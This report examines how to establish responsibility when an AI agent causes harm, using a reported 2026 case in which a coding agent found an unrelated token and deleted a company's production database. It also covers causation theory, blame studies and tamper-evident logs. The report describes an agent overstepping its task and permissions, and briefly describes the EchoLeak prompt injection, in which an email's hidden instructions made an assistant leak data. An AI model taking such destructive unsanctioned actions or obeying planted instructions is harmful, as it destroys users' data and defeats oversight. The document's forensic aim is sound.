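# Establishing who is responsible when an AI system misbehaves and its developer, integrator and operator disagree

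## The parties to a dispute and what each must prove

When an AI system causes harm, usually one company (the developer) trained the model, another (the integrator) built a product around it, and a third organisation (the operator) used the product. Each may blame the others, and each holds only part of the record. Working out who is responsible draws on computer forensics, theories of causation, accident investigation, and contract and liability law. The problem has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line, because an agent can do damage before anyone reads its output.

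A case from April 2026 has most of the features of these disputes. An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder and its cloud provider then each published an account of what had gone wrong.

### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud infrastructure provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the following account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X of 25 April 2026. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes commands to an online service,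 and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, which held the production database used by PocketOS's customers. Railway's API, the interface that lets other software send it commands, deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Farrant (2026), in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*, put the outage at more than 30 hours.

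The deletion happened on 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures. Crane wrote on the 25th that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but that day was a Saturday.

Crane blamed two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop such commands, but they did not stop this one. He called Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they were architectural and affected every customer. Railway's API deleted volumes without confirmation, its backups were on the same volume as the data, and a token that PocketOS had created only to manage web domains had full permissions. He said little about Anthropic and left "model-level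 responsibility versus integration-level responsibility" for a later post.

Railway published its account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, four days later, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and that the API had accepted its request like any other authenticated request. He disputed Crane's claim that Railway had no limited tokens, saying that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, and that this token had the broadest scope available. But he conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that a deletion through the API took effect at once, whereas users could undo the same deletion in Railway's dashboard for 48 hours. Railway has since added the same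 delay to the API.

Railway recovered the data. Crane posted the news on 27 April, as *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whatever the customer's settings, and *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) attributes the recovery to the provider's own backups. It is less clear what happened to the backups PocketOS could see. Abdelwahab wrote that the call made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but also that Railway now delays "the delete on the backups themselves", which suggests that the call did delete them.

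At the time of the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X thought PocketOS was at least as much to blame, because it had given critical work to an agent that could reach real data. One reader commented under Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), "You are responsible for your system." Crane replied to such critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it". A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, instead blamed the model because it had issued the command, whatever Cursor had promised.

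Railway's account corroborates the end of Crane's story but little of the beginning. Railway could see the request, the token's scope and the volume. The staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the choice of model, the safety rules and the agent's written "confession" all come from Crane. Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway could not see the agent's instructions and was probably repeating Crane. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the same limitation for owners of affected systems in general, who see the loss or the odd requests but not the deployment behind them.

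Later records add little independent support. The AI Incident Database entry relies on three press reports that all retell Crane's post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, lists significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. Months later, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still describes the backups as unrecoverable in what is evidently the same case.

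### The parties and the parts of an agent

Anthropic is the developer in this case, and it trains the model and supplies it to others. Anysphere is the integrator, the organisation that builds a product around a model by adding instructions, tools and software. PocketOS, which used the product, is the operator. Railway is an infrastructure provider and made no part of the AI system, but its API determined what the agent's command could do. The car rental firms had no part in any of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls such people recipients.

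Sources use these words differently. Reed and colleagues call the integrator a "deployer". Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, which here is PocketOS. The AI Incident Database lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic together as alleged developers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts incidents by the Act's definitions, therefore tells its coders to ignore the databases' own "developer" and "deployer" fields.

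Reed and colleagues argue that the developer, integrator and operator each know different things about the system. The developer knows the model's limits and known failures but not how customers will use it. The integrator adapts it to the setting where harm occurs, often with fewer technical resources. The operator understands its own use best but may never hear of weaknesses the others have found. They add that some risks arise only when components interact, so no party could have seen them in its own part.

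The agent has five parts: the model, the system prompt, the scaffold, the tools and the permissions. The model produces text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request. Operators can often add project rules to it. The scaffold is ordinary software that combines the instructions, the request and any relevant files into one input, sends it to the model, and reads the reply. If the reply contains a command for one of the tools, the scaffold may ask the user to approve it, then runs it and returns the result to the model for the next step. Permissions, such as tokens and account rights, determine what the command can do.

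The PocketOS deletion therefore required components from several parties. The model wrote a command, Cursor ran it, a token on PocketOS's machine authorised it, and Railway's API executed it. The last column below is based on how such products normally work.

| Part | Who controlled it at PocketOS | Who would hold its records |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic: training and test results |
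| System prompt and project rules | Anysphere; PocketOS for the project rules | Each author: dated versions of its text |
| Scaffold | Anysphere; PocketOS for the settings | Anysphere and PocketOS: software version, settings, step-by-step trace |
| Tools | Anysphere supplied them; PocketOS let them run | PocketOS: command history on its machine |
| Permissions | Railway set the available scopes; PocketOS created and stored the token | Railway: when the token was issued and used; PocketOS: the file |
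| Storage API and backups | Railway | Railway: request logs and backup history |

Crane and Railway both published the delete command, and Crane published the agent's explanation of it. Neither published the trace, which records all of the model's inputs and outputs during the run.

### Three questions that disputes run together

Arguments about the case slide between what happened, what caused it and who must answer for it. Different evidence settles each.

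Records are used to establish what happened, and *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for handling insurance losses that involve AI, distinguishes two levels of detail. Event reconstruction establishes the sequence of actions. State reconstruction establishes what the system consisted of at the time: the active instructions, the model and its configuration, the tools and credentials it could use, and the approvals. In the PocketOS case, the sequence of actions is nearly settled, but the state of the system at the time is not.

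The clearest gap in the public account is what the agent was instructed to do. Leung and colleagues write that it had reportedly been told not to touch production. Crane's post mentions "explicit safety rules" but does not quote them. The only public wording comes from the agent's later explanation, which cites rules against guessing and against destructive *git* commands. Git commands act on a store of code, so the second rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a cloud volume. Crane also does not say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command or was running with approvals switched off, and neither he nor Railway explains how the production volume's identifier got into the request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the public account neither reconstructs nor audits the text that reached the agent. Nobody has alleged or ruled out that a planted instruction redirected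 it.

Proving causation requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and a log alone is not enough for that. On the published facts, the database would probably have been saved if any one of four things had happened: the agent had stopped to ask, Cursor had blocked the command, the token had covered only staging, or the API had waited 48 hours. Showing that one factor was necessary therefore does not rule out the others, and theories of causation differ over how to treat such cases.

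The best evidence comes from changing one factor while holding the others constant. Kaya and colleagues did this with six small models and nine kinds of database over 9,468 trials. With the databases on their default settings, the share of trials that ended in permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, and from zero to 15% depending on the database. These figures are not direct evidence about PocketOS, because the models were far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 and in more than half of the loss trials the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of one table. But they are evidence against any general assumption that either the model or the infrastructure must be the main cause.

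Who must answer for a loss depends on the duties set by contracts, statutes and professional standards. A company may have contributed to a loss and owe nothing for it, or owe compensation for a failure in someone else's component because it accepted that risk. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines Cursor's terms of service, which make the user responsible for evaluating the use of any suggestion. If the user enables a feature that runs code without manual review, the terms also put the risk of data loss on the user. The quoted version dates from 13 August 2026, almost four months after the deletion, so it does not show what PocketOS had agreed to in April. Liability law determines how far such terms are enforceable.

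### What each side would have to prove

An operator or integrator that claims the model was defective cannot prove it by the bad command alone, since every current model makes some mistakes. It would have to show that the model had clear enough instructions and that, given the same inputs, it takes the harmful step more often than a competently made model would, or more often than its developer had led customers to expect. This requires the exact model version, the full input, and repeated runs of that model and others for comparison. For example, Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's credential in a database table where agents might find it. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34.

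The developer has a good reply even to a result like that, because the model always runs inside other software that affects how it behaves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment that tested 20 pairings of model and scaffold on 328 risky tasks each, for 6,560 trials in all. Safety varied with the pairing and with the way the risk reached the agent. A failure rate measured in one product therefore may not apply to another, so the accuser would need to test the model inside the product that failed.

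A party claiming that a product was badly built must explain what a better one would have done. To make that claim against Anysphere, PocketOS would have to establish which guardrails were active in its version of Cursor, whether they were meant to catch a command sent to an outside service, and that a working guardrail would have blocked this command. Crane cites earlier failures, including a December 2025 bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent, which a Cursor team member acknowledged. These failures make a weakness plausible but do not show that the same weakness contributed to the April incident. The evidence against Railway is much stronger. Railway had already built a safer design into its dashboard, which delayed deletions by 48 hours, but not into its API.

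A supplier who says PocketOS gave the agent too much access must show what PocketOS did and what it could reasonably have known. The parties agree that PocketOS created the token and left it where the agent could access it. Crane says he had no idea the token could delete volumes, and Railway's concession about the token process supports him. His position on backups is weaker, because by his own account Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". If PocketOS had switched off approvals, Anysphere could also cite that.

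PocketOS could answer that last charge by showing that a person had checked the command, but such a check may leave no trace. Farrag and Saber examined the documentation of four coding agents and the platforms around them, and found no record that would show a user had done the checking the terms require. A stored approval proves that somebody or something approved, but not that anyone understood what they were approving.

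Each accuser also depends on records that the accused holds. PocketOS needs Anysphere's software history to show how Cursor handled the command, and Anysphere needs Railway's to show how the token came to be so powerful. These records may not be kept for long. In its app directory listing on Slack, a workplace messaging service, Anysphere states that it keeps customer data while an account is active or where it needs the data for purposes such as resolving disputes, and destroys outdated or unused data "at the earliest reasonable opportunity". A customer who closes its account before asking for the trace may therefore lose its best evidence.

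## How theory decides which contributor caused a failure

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. On the published facts of the PocketOS deletion, four contributors pass: the choice of model, the scaffold that ran the command, the stored token and the API that deleted without delay. The test doesn't rank them, because a factor either passes or fails, so Crane and his critics could all apply it correctly and still blame different contributors.

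The result also depends on what replaces the removed factor. The useful comparison is with another model that PocketOS could have chosen, because with no model at all there would have been no agent and no deletion. All six models in the trials by Kaya and colleagues lost data some of the time, so a different model might only have made the loss less likely. A 48-hour delay in Railway's API would almost certainly have prevented it, but a yes-or-no test cannot express that difference.

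### Duplicate causes and backup causes

The but-for test fails when more than one contributor did enough to cause the harm alone. Suppose two agents independently order the deletion of the same storage volume at the same moment. If either agent had not acted, the volume would still have been deleted, so neither passes the test and the loss appears to have no cause. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) discusses a real example from a siege in London, where three police marksmen shot a man and each wound would have killed him by itself.

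The test also fails when a backup cause is waiting. Suppose one agent deletes the volume a minute before a scheduled clean-up job would have. The volume would have been lost anyway, so under the test the agent is not a cause, even though it deleted the volume. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test.

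One attempted repair is to describe the harm more exactly. Without the first marksman's shot, the man would not have died in exactly the way he did. Lagnado and colleagues reject this because what matters is whether he died. The same reasoning applies to a database that would have been lost a minute later anyway.

*Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) refers to precedents in which courts did not require but-for causation. A well-known alternative to the but-for test is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that factor, as is true of each of the two simultaneous deletion commands.

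### The Halpern-Pearl account

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more formal answer. Their method starts with a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. A simple model for PocketOS has five variables: whether the language model issued the command, whether the scaffold let it through, whether the token covered production, whether the API deleted immediately, and whether the data was lost. The last variable is true only if the other four are.

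An event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions. First, the event and the harm both happened. Second, changing the event would have prevented the harm, if necessary with some other variables held fixed. Third, the cause includes nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a forest fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" does not qualify as a cause, because the sneeze is unnecessary.

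The versions of the definition differ over which values an investigator may assign to the other variables. The original version, from 2001, allows values that never occurred. To test one of the two deletion commands, an investigator may suppose that nobody sent the other. The loss then depends on the command being tested, so each command is a cause. The modified version, introduced in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), allows only the values the variables actually had. Since the agents sent both commands, neither is a cause alone. The pair is the cause, and each command is "part of a cause".

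When there is a backup, the original and modified versions agree if the causal model includes enough detail. A model that includes only who threw can't distinguish Suzy from Billy. If the model also includes whose rock hit, an investigator using the modified version can keep fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, then remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Keeping actual facts fixed in this way never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. The original version reaches the same result by imagining that Billy did not throw, with an extra condition that stops the same argument from making his throw a cause. For the deleted volume, the model needs to include which process carried out the deletion, and a log can show this.

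In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 was enough, each company is a cause under the original definition, but under the modified one only the two together are a cause. If it took 80, only A is a cause under the modified definition. Under the original, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, because B's 60 would then have made the difference. Halpern writes that in law one typically wants to count B as a contributor, and doubts that this should depend on how much A could have dumped.

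Which contributor counts as a cause always depends on the causal model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that a model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused a man's cancer. Likewise, a model that treats Railway's instant deletion as a fixed background condition cannot show it to be a cause. Adding detail can also change the finding. If the equations distinguish a fire started by lightning alone, by a match alone and by both, the lightning and the match each become a full cause under the modified definition. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because it directs the argument to which model best describes the world. In court, an expert's conclusion is therefore only as good as the choice of variables, and each party has an interest in that choice.

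### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the original definition from a yes-or-no answer to a number. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those six voters scores 1. The three marksmen score 1/3 each.

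At PocketOS, k is zero for all four contributors, so each scores 1. The scores are not shares, so they need not add up to one. Lagnado and colleagues note that this fits legal practice in some areas, since courts do not shorten murder sentences just because several people took part. But if ten agents each do enough alone to cause a loss, the formula gives each only 1/10, with the awkward result that adding careless participants lowers everybody's score.

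Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the responsibility a party should have expected to bear given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Crane's statement that he had no idea the token could delete volumes is an argument about blame in this sense and does not affect whether the token was a cause. Chockler and Halpern add that legal arguments may depend on what a person should have known, and that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions.

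The scores are also sensitive to technical choices. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports simulations of agents playing a card game, in which the modified definition often violated two properties that its authors considered desirable. Correcting for these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method. An expert who presents such a score should therefore say which definition they used.

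### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, does produce shares. It is the average amount that each contributor adds when the contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In symbols, contributor i's share is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of contributors, the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out, and v(S) is the probability of harm when only the members of S act as they really did.

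The calculation for PocketOS starts with safe versions of all four contributors and restores the real ones one at a time. The loss cannot happen until the fourth is restored, so whichever contributor comes last raises the probability of the loss from 0 to 1. Each contributor comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, so each has a share of 6/24, or one quarter.

The shares become unequal when some contributors could have done more than others to prevent the harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two self-driving vehicles approach an icy junction and neither brakes. Had they tried, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The probability of a crash is 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second does, 0.2 if only the first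 does, and 0.12 if both do. The first vehicle's share is half of (0.6 − 0.12) plus half of (1 − 0.2), which is 0.64. The second's share, calculated the same way, is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both vehicles braked.

The same calculation can account for the doubt about PocketOS's choice of model. If the best alternative model would still have sent the delete command half the time, and the other three contributors remain strictly necessary, the model's share falls from 1/4 to 1/8 and each of the others rises to 7/24. Only repeated runs could show whether that rate is right.

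An equal split of causal credit does not imply equal fault, because the calculation leaves out who owed a duty to whom, who knew of the danger, and how easily each party could have removed it. For example, it does not include the fact that Railway already had delayed deletion in its dashboard. The shares also depend on how one counts the contributors. If keeping the backups on the same volume counts as a fifth necessary contributor, each contributor's share drops to one fifth and Railway, which controlled two of the five, goes from 25% to 40%. Someone also has to decide what the "safe version" of each contributor would have been, which is partly a judgment about what each party ought to have done.

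The law can consider fault after causation. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) show that the two steps together correspond to a weighted Shapley value, in which some parties count for more than others.

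### Reporting cause, responsibility and accountability separately

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that investigators of multi-agent systems make separate findings on cause, responsibility and accountability. It is a conceptual design built around logs that the agents cannot alter. It identifies causes using the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and measures each agent's responsibility with Shapley values. Accountability then passes from each agent to the person or company it acted for, weighted by what that party could foresee and control.

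Sardianos and colleagues worry about "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents until no single one is a but-for cause. To detect it they propose a number called the synergy residual:

ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(each)) / v(all)

Here v has a slightly different meaning, which is how much the probability of harm falls when we remove an agent or group of agents. With two redundant agents, removing either alone changes nothing and removing both prevents the harm, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. In a two-step chain, where the second agent acts on the first one's output, removing either prevents the harm, so ρ = (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1. For the four PocketOS contributors, the same formula gives (1 − 4)/1 = −3.

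| Situation | But-for causes | Causes under the modified definition | Degree of responsibility | Shapley shares | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four necessary contributors | All four | All four | 1 each | 1/4 each | −3 |
| Two-step chain | Both | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each | −1 |
| Two redundant agents | Neither | Only the pair together | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1 |
| One agent acts, a backup waits | Neither | The one that acted | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 each | 1 |

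The Shapley shares in the table are equal in every row, even though each agent in a chain could have prevented the harm alone and a redundant agent could not. The residual separates these two cases, but telling a redundant agent from a backup that never acted also requires the list of causes.

Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the residual or studied it on systems that are partly redundant and partly sequential. They also warn against reading 1 − ρ as the portion of the harm that individuals caused. Duplicating components for reliability produces the same high residual as laundering. The scores in the table use the original definition because, as Sardianos and colleagues explain, the formula 1/(1+k) does not carry over to the modified one, which permits no changes to other facts, and those changes are what k counts.

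No measure of blame is likely to settle who is responsible. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several ways to divide blame among agents and concludes that no single one is best, because there are conflicts between the properties people might want from such a method.

### How people assign causes and blame

Judges and jurors rely on ordinary judgment rather than formulas such as Shapley values, so it matters how the two differ. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited almost 700 people in the UK and the US for five online experiments. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated each party as a cause and for blame on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI scored 80.4 as a cause and 78.4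 for blame, while the user scored 42.2 and 45.

A second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied who made the decisions:

| Who decided | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 |

So participants looked for whoever had chosen the harmful act, even if someone else carried it out. But they judged people more harshly than machines. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack, the human scored above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30.

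The fourth experiment added the developer, which had either ignored the results of its security tests or not run them. When the AI itself had chosen to hack, the 78 participants whose answers counted rated the developer and the AI about equally causal but blamed the AI more. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's almost unchanged. So people who see an AI system as a main cause still hold its developer responsible.

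In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool at 78.4, the language model at 68.7 and the user at 25.0, compared with 50.9 for the user when the AI was presented as a single system. A developer that supplied only the model might therefore benefit from a description that separates the model from the scaffold, and an operator might benefit even more. As with the Shapley value, the result depends on how many contributors are listed. The participants rated short fictional stories with undisputed facts, and the 50.9 came from a different group, so the size of the effect in a real dispute is uncertain.

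A court that divides fault into percentages sets a different task, because the shares must add up to 100 and none can go to the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 199 American mock jurors, each of whom judged two of four cases. When the AI was an option, 36% of jurors assigned it some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the company that had deployed the system. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because everyone's share grows when one party is removed. After correcting for this, the shift remained in 27% of cases.

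In one case, which resembled PocketOS, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server. The victim managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. With the AI excluded, participants assigned the victim 41.2% of the fault on average.

The jurors' division of fault also conflicts with the symmetry of the Shapley value, which gives equal shares to parties that contribute equally. Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Parties that ranked higher on these answers received at least as much fault in 84.0% of comparisons, against 57.6% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37.3% of the time, against 26.9% by chance.

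Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure consistently matched human judgment. A model by Lagnado and colleagues came closer by combining whether a contributor made a difference with how important it seemed before anyone acted. The model would assign more responsibility to a failed guardrail that its maker had advertised as protection than to a failed obscure setting, even if either would have prevented the loss.

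The law judges a party's conduct as well as whether it caused the harm. Killoran and Park (2026) write in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that courts ask "which human actors made which decisions under what obligations". A party can be a full cause of a harm without breaching any obligation. The inquest into the London siege accepted that the marksmen had shot the man dead and ruled that they had fired lawfully. It also criticised how the police had handled the siege, but decided that those failings had not contributed to his death.

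## Logs and provenance records

Formal measures of causation need facts, such as what instructions the agent had, whether a guardrail received the command, and what the token allowed. Investigators get these facts from logs, which list events in the order they happened, and from provenance records, which show where a model version, an instruction or a file came from and who changed it. In the PocketOS case, the public has seen one logged command and hardly any provenance records.

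### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of agent incidents into three categories. System factors are fixed features of the product, such as its training data, system prompt and scaffold. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page containing planted instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled its inputs: overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, or carrying out a sound plan incorrectly. The term "cognitive" does not imply a human-like mind.

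To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Activity logs should contain the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including filters and the code that interprets the model's replies. A log of only the user's request and the final result cannot show whether the model issued a bad command or another component corrupted a correct one. System documentation covers exact versions, training methods and changes between versions. After a serious incident, the investigator may also need access to the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, and what state it was in before and after the incident.

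The pairs in the first two columns below follow Ezell and colleagues, and the last column applies them to PocketOS.

| Possible explanation | Record that tests it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions did not forbid the deletion | System prompt and project rules as they stood that day | A rule that covers cloud volumes, or the lack of one |
| Someone planted an instruction | Every file, web page and tool result in the model's input | Text asking for a deletion, and a change of course after it |
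| The scaffold let the command through | Inputs and outputs of each filter and approval step | Whether a guardrail received the command and how it responded |
| The model misread clear instructions | The model's full input, reasoning and output | A clear rule in the input, then a command that breaks it |
| A recent update introduced the fault | Change logs for the model, prompt and scaffold | A relevant change shortly before 24 April |
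| A tool did more than its users expected | Tool version, its documentation at the time, its state before and after | A difference between documented and actual effects |

Public information is rarely detailed enough to show why an AI system misbehaved. EchoLeak, for example, was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's scaffold (the software around the model) had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To determine that, they would have needed the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning,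 which the advisories left out.

Even complete activity logs lack some facts. If an agent works in a browser, screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Users also have information that no supplier has, such as which accounts they let the agent use and what software was on their machine.

### A sample log entry

The invented entry below records one tool call similar to the one at PocketOS. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a text or file, and any change to either produces a different code.

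| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 43; 3 March 2026, 10:02:11 UTC | In what order did things happen? |
| Run and scaffold version | Run 7c1e; coding agent 2.4.1 | Which software ran the command? |
| Model version | example-model-2026-02-01 | Which model should an expert test? |
| System prompt version | 118, fingerprint b7d0… | What standing instructions applied? |
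| Project rules version | 12, fingerprint 5e1a… | What had the operator added? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, no seed available | How much randomness was there in the output? |
| Input | Fingerprint 03aa…, full text in separate storage | What had the model read by then? |
| Tool and arguments | Cloud API 3.2: delete volume 881 | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Permission used | Token 17, all projects, created by J. Smith | Why did the service accept the command? |
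| Approver | None; J. Smith had switched approvals off | Did a person have a chance to stop it? |
| Tool result | Success, volume deleted | What did the command do? |
| Previous fingerprint | e90c… | Has anyone altered the log? |

Logs can easily omit the arguments of a tool call. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined a draft standard on agent identity from the IETF, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent had asked to delete a storage volume but not which one.

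The approver field may also be unreliable, because when a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's own interface, the software under investigation records the click. A permission for the exact action, issued by a separate authorization server before the agent acts, is better evidence. The IETF draft likewise does not count a confirmation in the interface as authorization by itself.

### How a hash-chained log works

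An ordinary log is a file that its owner can edit. A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable, usually by linking each entry to the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, has a typical version:

1. The software writes a new entry and gives it the next number in sequence.
2. It combines the entry, its number and the previous entry's fingerprint, and computes a new fingerprint from all three.
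3. It stores the new fingerprint with the entry and uses it again in step 2 for the next one.
4. To check the log, an investigator recomputes every fingerprint from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

In symbols, the fingerprint of entry n is

h(n) = H( h(n − 1), n, entry n )

where H is a standard function such as SHA-256.

Suppose entry 42 records that the agent read a file containing a token, and someone later changes the file's name in the log. The stored fingerprint of entry 42 no longer matches its contents. If the forger recomputes that fingerprint, it no longer matches the copy stored in entry 43. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute the fingerprint of every later entry too.

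Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite the chain very quickly, so the chain needs an anchor. The log's owner regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a timestamping service, or puts it in storage that nobody can overwrite. A rewritten chain will then not match the saved fingerprint.

Hash chains are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Crosby and Wallach later arranged the hashes in a tree, which lets an investigator check that one entry belongs to a log without reading all the others. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses such trees. The tree structure suits disputes between companies because a company can prove that one entry is genuine without disclosing the rest.

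### Integrity and completeness

A hash chain tests a log's integrity, or whether anyone has altered its entries, which is separate from whether the log is complete. Sequence numbers can reveal entries that someone removed later, because a log that goes from 41 to 43 has an obvious gap. They do not help if the software never recorded an event, because the next recorded event takes the next number.

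Zhao proves this point by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the second, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so no method that uses only the log can distinguish them, however strong the log's signatures are.

| What happened to the log | Hash chain and sequence numbers | With the latest fingerprint held outside | With a separate recorder |
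|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited or deleted a middle entry | Detectable unless they recomputed the rest | Detectable | Detectable |
| Someone cut off the last entries | Not detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| The software never recorded an event | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |
| The software recorded an event that never happened | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |

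The third column assumes that the owner handed over the fingerprint after writing the original entries and before anyone tampered with them. The last column assumes that the separate recorder could observe the event.

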